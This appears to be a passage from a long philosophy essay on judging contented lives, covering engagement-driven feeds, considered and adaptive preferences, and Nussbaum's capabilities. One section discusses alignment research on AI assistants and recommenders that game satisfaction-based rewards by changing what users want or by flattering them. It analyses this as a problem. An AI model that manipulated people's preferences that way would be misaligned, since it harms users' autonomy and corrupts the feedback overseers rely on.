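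Some moreishness can be good for people. If more tempting items are also somewhat more valuable, so that $\bar v = 3 + p$, the reflective self does best at about $p = 0.55$, where he gains roughly 11.5 instead of 10. A platform that maximizes time would raise $p$ to about 0.94, where he watches nearly 20 items and again gains nothing. People can also spend more time and get less value for reasons other than moreishness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in an earlier version of the same paper, describe someone looking for a video on how to pair earphones with a phone. A string of mediocre videos would keep him there longer than one good video that answered his question at once, but would be less useful to him.

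The remedies also use an inside standard, so nobody has to rank gossip below science. The platform could ask people afterwards how they feel about a session. If $p$ is larger than $q$, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, and a platform that found this pattern would have reason to distrust its engagement figures. It could also ask people how long they want to stay and compare the answer with how long they actually stay. Experiments on social media have measured regret of this kind. Or it could insert breaks. If a tenth of the feed in the fourth row of the table consisted of breaks, with no value, no moreishness and a $q$ close to 1, the formulas would give a session of about ten items and a gain of about 5.

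The model is less good at explaining how a person ends up worse off. The reflective self foresees the whole session and can stay away, so the platform can use up all the benefit but can't leave him worse off on average than if it didn't exist. The man in case D means to stay ten minutes and stays three hours. If each item lasts two minutes, he wants five items and watches ninety. For him to open the app knowing this, each of the first five would have to be worth at least 18 times as much to him as whatever else he could do in the same two minutes. More likely, he underestimates the pull of the feed every evening. He can then end up worse off, but Kleinberg and his co-authors rule out such mistakes by assuming that users estimate their gain accurately.

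### Which want is the real one?

The more serious question is why the reflective self's gain should be the measure at all. Kleinberg and his co-authors acknowledge that one could credit a person with two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat those of the long-run self as the "actual" ones. In their model the impulsive self also gets something from each item, but $\mathbb{E}[S]$ excludes it. If it were included, and each extra item were worth 1.5 to the impulsive self on the same scale, the extra viewing would bring a net gain of 0.5 per item, and the longest session in the table would be the best one.

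The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff calls this the selection problem. When a person's preferences conflict, somebody has to select the ones that count towards her welfare, and the conflict gives no basis for selecting them. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. The hour at which they chose is a poor reason for wanting a chocolate bar next week, but that doesn't show that they truly preferred something healthy, because people who have just eaten lunch may forget how hungry they get.

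When desires conflict, Frankfurt sides with the one the person wants to be moved by. But another philosopher, Gary Watson, objected in the 1970s that a second-order desire is only another desire, and that being about a desire gives it no special authority. The second-order desire may even be the distorted one. A man brought up to think homosexuality shameful may want, with all his heart, not to desire men. Few people now would say that this wish represents what he really wants and his love for his partner does not.

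Plans can also be mistaken. Suppose a man drops in on a friend's party, meaning to stay ten minutes, and stays three hours because each conversation draws him into the next. He has departed from his plan as far as the man with the feed did, but most people would think the plan was wrong and the evening did him good. A defender of considered preferences can reply that the guest is glad the next morning and the other man isn't. That seems the best answer that relies only on people's own wants, and it probably covers most real cases of this kind. But it judges the evening by what the man wants when he looks back, rather than by what he wanted when he made the plan. If the man with the feed wakes up happy about his three hours, a critic can't use this answer to fault them. The critic could still insist that conversation is worth more than videos, but that standard doesn't come from the man's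 own wants.

Judith Lichtenberg, in *Paternalism, Manipulation, Freedom, and the Good*, thinks it rarely helps to ask what someone "really" wants. People have many conflicting desires, and the word "really" suggests that some of them belong to somebody else. She accepts that we can often rank a person's desires, preferably from that person's own point of view. The view that people's considered wants condemn these outcomes has difficulty with cases where the person's point of view shifts.

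### Is there anyone inside to consult?

Preference purification works only if people have settled preferences behind their errors. Infante and colleagues, including Sugden, make the full case against such an "inner rational agent", which they describe as trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

Their argument relies on Thaler and Sunstein's example of a cafeteria. Customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter, and the director has to put something there. Thaler and Sunstein say that she should arrange the food as she thinks best for her customers, because the customers have no firm preferences about it. But if they have none, it is unclear whose judgement she is following when she makes them better off as judged by themselves.

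Infante and his co-authors imagine Joe, who takes the cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and the fruit if the fruit is. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with the errors removed. He has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and he knows precisely what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts showed that one choice was better, the arrangement of the counter would not influence him. But no known rule turns them into a single right answer for Joe. When reasoning doesn't settle the choice, SuperReasoner, who has all Joe's feelings, still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking it. A theorist might insist that a rational person must have a fixed preference anyway, but SuperReasoner would then have to make one up, and it would make little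 sense to say that Joe had it all along.

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, reflective ones. Infante and his co-authors argue against identifying the inner agent with the slow ones. The automatic processes evolved first, they say, and should be able to produce sensible action on their own. The reflective ones evolved later, largely as support, and we should not assume that they could run a life alone.

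They allow that some people uncontroversially make mistakes by their own standards, such as those who buy identical electricity from a more expensive supplier. They also think a two-part model of the mind may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Similarly, in case D, if the man sets timers, deletes the app and reinstalls it, he has shown which self he sides with, and his critics don't need to posit an imaginary agent to work that out. The objection has much more force in cases A and E. Someone asked to choose between her present life and permanent contentment may find that her answer depends on whether she thinks of the treatment as gaining contentment or as giving up her work. If careful thought doesn't remove that dependence, she may have no considered preference to respect.

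Sugden proposes the opportunity criterion as an alternative. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, calls Sugden's critique powerful but thinks economists can measure welfare on a different basis, one that is often implicit in their work.

### How much "full information" decides

Informed-desire theorists can avoid assuming an inner agent by saying that the person they describe is hypothetical, not hidden. But how they describe her can determine in advance whether she condemns the outcome.

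Hausman's list of flaws that distort preferences shows how this happens. It includes inattention and overconfidence, which sound like plain errors, but also inertia and conformity. Suppose a woman turns down a better-paid job because she likes to live as her neighbours do. Treating her conformity as a distortion assumes a view about how people ought to live. If we remove her conformity from her preferences along with her arithmetic mistakes, the result will look like her own judgement but will partly be Hausman's.

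Brandt wanted people to represent the facts vividly, but David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that the same facts can be presented as a diagram, a story or a film, and that each may move a person differently. None of these is the neutral version. Nor is more vividness always better. A person who vividly pictured everybody's digestion at every meal might stop wanting to dine with friends, but it would be strange to conclude that company at dinner had never been good for her.

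A fully informed judge also cannot know what some lives are like from the inside. David Sobel's 1994 example is an Amish life lived in ignorance of what the rest of society offers. Someone who knows what society offers cannot experience that ignorance. Similarly, the woman in the machine in case A believes that her friends are real. An adviser who keeps in mind that they aren't cannot share her experience, and one who forgets it is no longer fully informed. So a fully informed version of the woman may not be able to compare the two lives.

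If a man understands mathematics perfectly well and still prefers to count blades of grass, a strict informed-desire theorist has to accept that counting is best for him. Griffin requires people to appreciate the nature of what they desire, so one could object that the man hasn't properly appreciated what mathematics offers. But if proper appreciation includes seeing that mathematics is the better pursuit, the theorist is in effect relying on an objective list.

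Despite these problems, the appeal to information is still useful, as Lonnie's case shows. He wants to feel better and is wrong about milk, so correcting him involves no dispute about values. The problems grow the more the informed person would differ from the real one. They are small for someone who didn't know how long she would spend on an app, but large for the woman in case C, whose informed self would have the experience of a different childhood.

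### After years of contentment

The view also faces a difficulty when considered preferences change over time. Suppose that ten years after the treatment, the woman in case E calmly says she prefers her life as it is. She remembers her old work and friends, knows all the facts and is not speaking on impulse. By any ordinary test this is a considered preference. If she had been like Freud before the treatment, her considered preference then would have been the opposite.

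Economists face a mild form of this problem when a policy shapes the preferences they use to judge it. Fabian and Dold (2022) note in *Agentic preferences* that several critics regard this as a serious obstacle to nudging. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives an extreme form in *Transformative Experience* (2014), where she imagines that all your friends have become vampires. They tell you that it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you have done it. Their testimony is sincere and well informed, but becoming vampires made them think it is wonderful.

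Brandt came to believe that the idea of satisfying a person's desires over a whole life is unworkable because desires change. A six-year-old may want to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster, but nobody thinks he has to ride one at fifty if he no longer wants to. Brandt used happiness as the measure instead, and so gave up much of what distinguishes this view from hedonism.

A defender of considered preferences has to say whose reflection counts. If the earlier self's reflection always counts, people can complain about almost any deep change, including an education that altered their tastes or a religious conversion they are glad of. If the later self's always counts, any treatment that reliably produces approval is justified, and an AI could pass the test by altering the people it serves to make them approve.

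Under the more careful rule, a change is acceptable only if the person would endorse it on reflection both beforehand and afterwards. This rule protects Freud, and it rules out the Brand-New Life for anyone who would have turned the billionaire down, even if the complacency pill would have made her content. But the woman in case E was healthy and well informed when she accepted the treatment, and she has never regretted it. If her acceptance was as considered as it appears, the change meets both conditions.

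## The view that the fault lies in how the wants were formed

A man says he wants to give his house to a sect. His friends then learn that the sect kept him awake for four days and repeated its message until he agreed. Most people would stop treating the want as properly his, even without knowing what the sect believes. Some philosophers think that many less extreme cases resemble this one, and that a want can lose its authority because of how it was formed, whatever its object. If they are right, a critic could find fault with some contented lives without saying what a good life contains. The critic could also catch cases that a test of considered preference would miss, because whatever gave a person the want may also have shaped how she reflects on it.

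### The fox and the planner

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes* (1982) criticizes the form of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian of this kind would have to say that the fox in the fable is no worse off under a rule that keeps him from the grapes, since he has decided that they are sour. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he won't get them, so it is hard to justify the rule by pointing to his wants. Breakey faulted the fox for believing something false, but Elster's objection would hold even if the grapes were sour.

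Elster thinks some ways of coming to terms with a limit are fine. A runner whose knee gives out may knowingly take up swimming and work at liking it. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it doesn't threaten her autonomy, meaning her control over her own life. He thinks a planner can fit her wants exactly to her options, whereas someone who adapts like the fox in the fable, deciding that the grapes he can't reach are sour, tends to adjust too far and disparage whatever is out of reach.

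It is harder to say what the difference is. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three answers in Elster's 1983 book, also called *Sour Grapes*, and rejects them all. The first is that a "purely causal process" changes the fox's wants, but the planner's wants presumably have causes too. The second is that the planner notices the change and the fox doesn't. But people seldom notice how their wants arise, and it would be odd to think that getting hungry or sleepy threatens a person's control over their life.

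The third answer is that the planner's higher-order wants shape her other wants, while mere drives shape the fox's. Colburn objects with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she strongly wants to be rid of such disobedient wants. Her higher-order want may itself be a case of sour grapes, a response to how little her society offers an independent woman.

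### Explanations that have to stay hidden

Colburn begins his own answer by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to endorse her values if she reflected on them, even if she never does. Her reflection must also be independent, and Colburn thinks covert influence destroys independence. An influence on a want is covert when it explains the want but could not do so if the person were aware of it.

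He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, the defender of hedonism who has also written about advertising. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and in the interval people want ice cream. If you ask them why, they will talk about the ice cream. Once they learn about the frames, they have to change their explanation. Either they find reasons of their own for wanting ice cream, or they disown the want, which then becomes an unwelcome craving.

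Crisp thinks ordinary advertising often works the same way. He imagines a cosmetics brand, Pongo Peach, whose advertisements tie it to the buyer's unconscious desire for adventure. An advertisement that said outright "Do you have a sense of adventure? Then use this brand of cosmetics" would only make people laugh.

Colburn explains why hiddenness matters so much by comparing the reasons a person gives for what she does with the reasons an observer would give. If a man says he plays the harp because he has long wanted to play it well, an observer explaining his hobby will normally give the same reason. But an observer explaining the behavior of a brainwashed cult member will ignore her account of seeing the light. Her own view of what is worthwhile plays no part in that explanation, so she can't be said to have decided for herself.

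The fox is in the same position. He couldn't go on giving sourness as his reason for not wanting the grapes if he saw that he thought them sour only because he couldn't reach them. The swimmer, by contrast, can admit that she swims because of her knee and still want to swim just as much. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, so a want that passes his test may still be faulty in some other way.

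### The drug, the village and the feed

In case B, the woman wants her injection every morning because of the drug. She can explain this fully while reaching for the needle, and the want doesn't weaken, so nothing about it is covert. If she is also glad of her craving, she meets Colburn's other condition.

Case C depends on how the woman's wants came to be small, which the description leaves open. Suppose she once hoped to go to school, learned that she couldn't, and came to think of school as a waste of time. Then she is like the fox, and her saying that she has enough is poor evidence that she does. But if she decided as a girl that pining for school would spoil her life, and taught herself to enjoy what was close at hand, she is a planner. She is equally poor and wants the same things in both cases, but a critic can discount her wants only in the first.

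That is awkward for anyone who thinks both women have missed something. The philosopher David Zimmerman, whom Colburn cites, raises a related worry about Elster. A person with very few options may set out to get rid of every desire that makes her unhappy. Zimmerman calls this self-abnegation, and on Elster's account it is hard to tell apart from character planning.

The woman in case C may also never have wanted school, because nobody she knew had gone. Whether her ignorance is a covert influence depends on how much detail the explanation of her wants includes. She could say "I want little because I have seen little", and this would remain true after she said it. But she can't truthfully say "I don't want to study chemistry because I have never heard of chemistry", since she would need to have heard of it to say so. Colburn's definition doesn't specify how detailed the explanation should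 be, so the test gives no firm answer when deprivation has kept a want from forming, as opposed to removing one.

In case D, the man wants to see how a video ends. It is on his screen because the company's software predicted that he would stay for it. He can know this, as many users of such apps presumably do, and still want to see the ending just as much. Some feeds might fail Colburn's test. Suppose he watches longer when he feels left out, so the software picks videos of other people's parties. A caption explaining this might well remove the want, as it would for Pongo Peach. But if he reads the caption and watches until one in the morning anyway, his want passes the test even though he has lost his evening. The conflict between his plan and his impulse, which the considered-preference view relies on, explains more of what is wrong in case D than the origin of his wants does.

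### Systems that change the wants they serve

How a want was formed matters more when the thing that satisfies it can also change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. In a second version, the assistant's training has rewarded it for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. She eats badly, without guilt, and is truly satisfied. Training that rewards satisfaction will favour whatever produces it, including a change in Alice, even if nobody intends this.

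Alignment methods commonly assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that gives every action a score according to how much she wants it. Carroll and colleagues let the rule change. At step $t$ the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods, and $R_{\theta}(a)$ is the score that she gives action $a$ when she is in state $\theta$. The system's actions can move her from one state to another. Over $H$ steps, someone has to choose whose scores to add up. Three of the simplest choices, leaving out the state of the outside world, are:

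$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$$

The first uses the wants she starts with, the second uses whatever she wants at each moment, and the third uses the wants she ends up with.

Suppose Nora wants to learn Portuguese, and each week her assistant can steer her towards lessons or light videos. Learning is slow, so she scores a week of lessons 6 out of 10 and a week of videos 1. After two weeks of videos, she wants only to relax, and she scores a week of videos 10 and a week of lessons 2. Her new want is much easier to satisfy, since videos are easy to supply and always please her.

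| Wants used to score ten weeks | Lessons every week | Videos every week |
|---|---|---|
| The wants Nora started with | 60 | 10 |
| Whatever she wants each week | 60 | 82 |
| The wants she has at the end | 60 | 100 |

An assistant that maximizes Nora's satisfaction week by week will therefore give up on Portuguese and change what she wants instead, accepting two poor weeks in exchange for eight perfect ones. This is the worst thing it could have done by the wants she started with, and the best by the wants she ends with.

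Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems come close to the second and third measures. A recommender system that learns from clicks over a long period scores each item by what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot developers commonly ask people to compare finished answers and train the system towards the ones they prefer. This resembles scoring by final wants, because people judge the conversation after it has affected them, so the system can raise its score by flattering them.

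Shortening the period over which the system plans helps in some cases. Over four weeks, Nora's lessons score 24 and the videos 22, so an assistant that plans no further ahead than that will stick with lessons. From five weeks on, the videos score higher. But some influence is rewarded immediately. A sensational headline gets a click today but leaves the reader disillusioned with the site later, so only a system that plans far enough ahead has a reason to avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

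### Earlier wants or later ones

Carroll and colleagues show that a system can also do harm by keeping to the wants people start with. They imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A system that served only his initial wants would encourage those patterns, even if he was about to start questioning them. They call this reward lock-in. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him at it after he finds that he hates the life, because he would have approved at the start.

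A pair of examples with identical numbers gives the clearest reason to look at how wants change. In one, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. In his natural state he scores being left alone 10 and being shown the material –100. Once the material has converted him, he scores seeing more of it 100 and being left alone –100. If the system scores itself by what Bob wants at each step and plans at least three steps ahead, it gets a higher total by showing him the material, since –100 + 100 + 100 is more than 10 + 10 + 10.

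Diana is lying tired on her couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic, is glad it did, and wants it to keep nudging her, including on days when she will be tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would object to what happens to Bob but have at most mixed feelings about what happens to Diana. So no formula based only on the scores can match what people are inclined to say about both cases.

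The view that the fault lies in how a want was formed can explain why Bob's case seems worse than Diana's. If Bob's conversion depends on forged evidence, he couldn't learn how he came by his new want and keep it on the same grounds, while Diana knows why her trainer is pestering her. But the methods could be swapped. A system could give Bob genuine documents and tell him that its makers profit when he reads more, and the trainer could get Diana off the couch by inventing a rival who has just overtaken her. Anyone who still minds more about Bob is probably judging what the wants are for, conspiracy theories or exercise, rather than how they were formed.

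Carroll and colleagues also try to avoid the choice between earlier and later wants. Under a condition they call unambiguous desirability, a system may act only if every self the person could become would score the result at least as high as the result of the system doing nothing. This generalizes a rule they credit to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, that a change is acceptable if the person would endorse it both before and afterwards. The condition protects Bob, but it also leaves Diana on her couch, because her tired self objects to every nudge. Each of the eight measures they compare either permits influence that seems undesirable or makes the system too cautious to be much use. They conclude that designers must balance caution against making judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their examples are tiny, and they assume that the system already knows everybody's scores.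 That assumption strengthens the conclusion, since even perfect knowledge of what Bob and Diana want wouldn't settle how to treat them.

Later work has mostly had the same problem. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that some participants used fewer features of each case when making moral choices in later sessions. They may have stopped weighing everything in front of them, in which case a designer should go by their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. The choices alone don't show which happened. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) similarly finds that, with AI companions, legitimate changes of preference are hard to separate from undue influence in practice.

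In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose governing the whole course of a person's changing wants. They want that course to stay coherent, grounded in evidence, within limits on manipulation, and open to the person's endorsement on reflection. They also want it to be "empowering under uncertainty". The first four requirements concern how wants change or what the person thinks of the change, so they fit the view that a want's history matters. The last is harder to apply without some idea of which abilities are worth having.

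### What good teachers do

A common objection to this approach is that every want has causes that people don't see. A woman may love the sea because of one happy week when she was three, or dislike a colour because of a school uniform. If unseen causes spoiled wants, hardly any would be unspoiled. Colburn's definition meets this objection fairly well. The woman can learn about the happy week, agree that it explains a great deal, and still love the sea, so her love did not depend on her being unaware of its cause.

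Education is a harder case. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies shape wants deliberately and approve of doing so. Aristotle thought that moral education should train desire through habit, and schools today try to cultivate fairness, tolerance and self-control. Much of this is done openly, or could be. But suppose a teacher locks a shelf of good novels and lets her ten-year-olds overhear that the books are too grown-up for them. The children pester her for the key, and by spring half the class reads for pleasure. Her trick worked only because they didn't see through it, so their first wish to read those books came from covert influence in Colburn's sense. Few parents would complain, but they would be furious if she had used the same trick to interest the children in scratch cards.

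A defender could say that the trick is a wrong in both cases, and that a love of reading makes up for it. That may be right, but it relies on reading being good for children, which is a judgement about the want's content. Or the defender could say that ten-year-olds don't yet have the autonomy that covert influence damages. But then the test doesn't apply to the years when people acquire many of their deepest wants, and it is little help with the woman in case C, whose wants were shaped by the conditions she grew up in.

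The best reply is that by spring the children know what novels are like and read them for that reason. They started because of the trick, but they continue because of the books. Colburn's treatment of the cinema suggests something similar, since the audience's want has a new explanation if they learn of the hidden frames and find their own reasons for eating ice cream. But this shifts attention from where a want came from to what keeps it going. One would find that out by telling the person the truth about the want and seeing whether she still has it. This is very nearly asking for her considered preference, with the history of the want added to the facts she should know. The addition is useful because people deciding whether to trust a want rarely ask who gave it to them. But the test isn't a separate standard, and it brings back the difficulties about which informed self to believe.

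Dale Dorsey, an American philosopher, argued in 2017 that adaptive preferences are "a red herring". If some adapted wants are a poor guide to a person's good, he argued, something other than the adaptation must explain why. Suppose a man who can't afford to travel comes to love the hills behind his house, and a woman who can't leave a cruel employer comes to want nothing better because she thinks she doesn't deserve it. Neither notices the change as it happens. Few people would want to correct the man. The woman's want seems worse because it rests on a false view of her own worth and leaves her open to further cruelty, and neither of these facts concerns adaptation. Elster's question about the grapes still applies. A landlord who has barred people from the hills can't defend himself by saying that they no longer want to go there, since his own fence is the reason. But that is an objection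 to his excuse, and it leaves open whether the people are worse off for no longer wanting the hills.

### Changing wants by consent

Colburn raises a further possibility in a footnote, crediting an anonymous referee. Someone who has tried and failed to change her own character might put herself in the hands of an expert in covert methods. She won't see how the expert changes her, but Colburn still treats this as a form of character planning, because she openly made the decision that matters.

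This seems right for ordinary purposes. A smoker who asks a hypnotist to put him off cigarettes has no complaint if he wakes up disliking them. But the same reasoning implies that in most of the troubling cases, too, there was no fault in how the wants were formed. The woman in case A wants to spend time with friends who don't exist, and if she learned the truth about them, she could not go on wanting their company for the same reasons. The influence on her could hardly be more covert, yet she arranged it herself and knew what she was arranging. The woman in case E also asked for her contentment, as does anyone who knowingly takes the billionaire's complacency pill.

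A critic could look for covert influence further back, in the wish to consent. Perhaps the woman in case E had adapted to a culture preoccupied with feeling good. Perhaps hopelessness about her work led her to undervalue it, as the fox undervalued the grapes. Friedman's obedient wife shows that such doubts are worth taking seriously, but the critic needs evidence beyond the choice itself. Inferring the influence from the choice would mean assuming that nobody thinking clearly could choose permanent contentment, which is a judgment about the value of contentment rather than about how her wish was formed.

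Consent is a weaker defence when it is broad and the changes come later. Somebody who agrees that an assistant may "help me become happier" hasn't agreed to any particular change, and may not be able to foresee which ones will follow. She can normally withdraw, but the assistant may also alter her wish to withdraw. Nora could have ticked a box giving this consent before her first week of videos, and by the third week she would have had no reason to untick it. Asking again at each step doesn't solve this, because each request goes to someone the last change has already altered. If the assistant hid what it was doing, Nora has good grounds to complain about how her wants were formed, and a ban on covertly changing people's wants would cover that. If it told her every Sunday what the videos were doing to her ambitions, and she read the message and agreed, the complaint would have to be that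 Portuguese was worth more than the videos.

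## The view that some lives are worse whatever the person thinks

Anyone who says that Portuguese was worth more than the videos, whatever Nora now thinks, is using an outside standard. Many people distrust such standards, and they have some reason to, since the legislators who outlawed gay sex were also sure they knew what a good life was. The best argument for an outside standard begins with poverty, where refusing to use one can also do harm.

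### Women who did not complain

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum spoke with women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses. They didn't think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) gathers this and other examples from Nussbaum's work, including that of Jayamma, the underpaid brick carrier whom Baber also discusses.

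Suppose a government can afford one new bus route and asks people how satisfied they are with their transport. City commuters who sometimes have to stand will complain, and the village women won't. If the government goes by satisfaction, the city gets the bus, and the women's low expectations become a reason to keep giving them nothing. Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen object that such measures favour the status quo.

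Baber would probably send the bus to the village too, because she thinks women like these would choose it if they could. Nussbaum wants a judgement that would hold even if they wouldn't choose it. She argues that how much people want something is a poor guide to how much it matters. Motorcyclists might pay a lot for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens wouldn't pay much for the right to vote, but of these two rights, a just society owes people only the right to vote.

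Nussbaum also has to explain why adapting is sometimes fine. A child who stops wishing she could fly has adapted to a limit, just as Jayamma has. To tell the two apart, she says, we need a theory of what people have a right to expect. Jayamma had a right to fair treatment at work, but the child has no right to be able to fly. On this view, the problem is that Jayamma lacked fair treatment, and it doesn't matter how she came to accept that.

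### Ten capabilities

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, sets out ten central capabilities, which are things a person must be able to do or be for her life to have human dignity. A society that doesn't guarantee all of them, up to some threshold, falls short of full justice however rich it is.

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health, including food and shelter.
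3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from assault, and choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought, with an adequate education.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving, and feeling longing, gratitude and justified anger.
6. Practical reason: forming an idea of the good and thinking critically about one's plans.
7. Affiliation: living with others, and having the social bases of self-respect.
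8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, through politics, property and work.

A capability requires both a developed ability and the means to use it. A woman who knows how to read but has no books lacks the capability to read. People may choose not to use a capability they have, so a person who fasts for religious reasons is not deprived in the way a starving person is. Nussbaum also mentions the Amish, who think it wrong to take part in politics but support everyone's right to vote.

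Her approach requires more than prohibitions. She contrasts the United States Constitution, which mostly lists what the government may not do, with the Indian one, which states what citizens shall have. She prefers the Indian version because a woman with a legal right to vote may be unable to use it if her family threatens to beat her for leaving the house. In case C nobody has broken a prohibition, but according to Nussbaum's list the woman's society still owes her a school.

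The list gives less help with the other cases, because it protects opportunities and these people had them. The man with the feed can put down his phone, and the woman who takes the drug still has the rest of her day. But permanent contentment (case E) presumably leaves a woman unable to grieve for a friend or be angry at an injustice, and both belong to the fifth capability. The woman in the experience machine can no longer live with other people. Nussbaum's list gives grounds for calling both lives deprived. But both women chose to give up these capabilities, and it is less clear what a list designed to protect choice implies about someone who uses one choice to end most of the others.

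### Developing what makes us human

Perfectionists are concerned with more than people's opportunities. They hold that there is an objective human good that people ought to pursue, whatever they want. In *Perfectionism* (1993), the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka describes a version in which the good life consists of developing to a high degree the properties that make humans human.

On this view, the man in case D loses something if he would otherwise have spent the evening using more of his abilities, even if he wakes up pleased with his videos. The woman in case E loses a great deal. But the drug in case B takes a minute to inject and changes nothing else in the user's day, so a perfectionist has almost as little reason to object to it as a hedonist does.

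A perfectionist has to decide which properties count. Humans are the only animals that commit arson, for example, so a perfectionist needs a reason to exclude arson other than that it is bad. A perfectionist can also judge a life less excellent without judging it worse for the person living it, and Hurka keeps these two claims separate. This makes his theory easier to accept but less useful to a critic who thinks the woman in case E has lost something herself.

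### Deliberation instead of override

The philosopher Serene Khader wants to use an idea of human flourishing without treating deprived women as dupes. She makes her case in a 2011 book, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* assesses in detail. In her definition, a preference is adaptive only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
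2. The person formed it in conditions that don't favour basic flourishing.
3. We believe she might be persuaded to change it by examining it and by living in better conditions.

Elster thought the fox's change of mind was irrational and unconscious, but Khader doesn't require adaptive preferences to be either. She also avoids saying that bad conditions cause them, because she doesn't want to portray the women as mere victims.

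Khader is most useful on how outsiders misjudge other people's lives. They may assume that what a woman chooses among bad options is what she wants overall. They may overlook a trade-off that somebody has forced on her. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing her husband would mean losing his income and her physical safety. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

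Khader calls her remedy deliberative perfectionism. Outsiders start with a vague and minimal idea of flourishing, then work out with the women concerned what it means locally and what would have to change. This answers much of the worry about paternalism if the women want to flourish. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader recommends assuming that people generally do, but she admits that some don't and that they are the difficult cases for her theory.

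Khader thinks that a choice can be rational and still come from an adaptive preference, and that outsiders should then change only the conditions the person chooses under. The book's reviewer is not fully convinced, and asks why anyone would call such preferences adaptive when nothing is wrong with them, rather than speak of choices made under bad conditions.

Khader's method suits case C well, because someone could ask the woman what she thinks of her life and build the school with her advice. It doesn't work for case E. That woman was healthy and well informed when she chose the treatment, so her wish fails the second condition. Ten years later there is nothing to deliberate with her about, since deliberation relies on some dissatisfaction or ambition that the treatment has removed. A critic could still say that her life doesn't count as flourishing, but she would have no part in reaching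 that judgment.

### Whose list?

Even a modest list may reflect its authors' culture more than they notice. The philosopher Alison Jaggar argues that Nussbaum and another feminist theorist, Susan Okin, unwittingly give a lopsided picture of injustice to women in poor countries. They suggest that local traditions do most of the harm, that Western countries have little to do with it and treat women better, and that Western theorists should expose injustice in other cultures. Khader similarly warns against mistaking difference for deprivation.

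Nussbaum treats her list as open to revision and states each item in general terms, so that Germany and the United States can reasonably have different laws on free speech. People with different religions can accept the list for political purposes and connect it to their own beliefs. She separates justifying the list from imposing it, and thinks that sanctions or force are right only in response to grave crimes against humanity.

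She won't let each society decide what goes on the list, though. Many traditional ideas of justice have made women second-class citizens, and she thinks girls should have an education whether or not their government agrees. She points out that Gandhi's demands were justified long before most people accepted them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a culture's approval is enough to make something just. She would presumably admit that it doesn't show that a particular philosopher has the right list.

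General wording also has a drawback. The ninth capability is play, including recreation, and the man with the feed gets three hours of recreation every evening. To call this the wrong kind, somebody would have to make the list more specific, which is where the authors' own tastes are most likely to get in.

### Two kinds of respect

Terlazzo, an American philosopher sympathetic to Nussbaum's project, raises an objection that would apply whoever drafted the list. She distinguishes two kinds of respect. A state shows *primary recognition respect* when it lets people live by their own values. It shows *secondary recognition respect* when it also treats them as authorities on their own good, whose ideas about it might be true. A state that follows Nussbaum's approach shows the first kind, because it offers opportunities without forcing anyone to use them. Terlazzo argues that it denies the second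 kind to anyone who thinks carefully and still rejects an item on the list.

Terlazzo illustrates this with American founding documents. The constitutional rule that each state gets two senators only settles how citizens who disagree will govern themselves together. The Declaration of Independence, however, calls it self-evident that all men are created equal. This is a claim about what is true, so it divides citizens into those with true moral beliefs and those with false ones. A state that endorses a list of what makes life fully human divides them in the same way. Terlazzo imagines a woman who has thought hard about genital cutting and wants it because she finds uncut genitals ugly. Even if such a state allows the operation, it tells her that her conviction could never be compatible with her flourishing.

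Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, acknowledges this difficulty. She says that her list seems to go against many preferences women have about their own lives and relies on an idea of critical reasoning that many people don't practise. In the late 1990s she had already begun to present the list as something citizens need accept only for political purposes.

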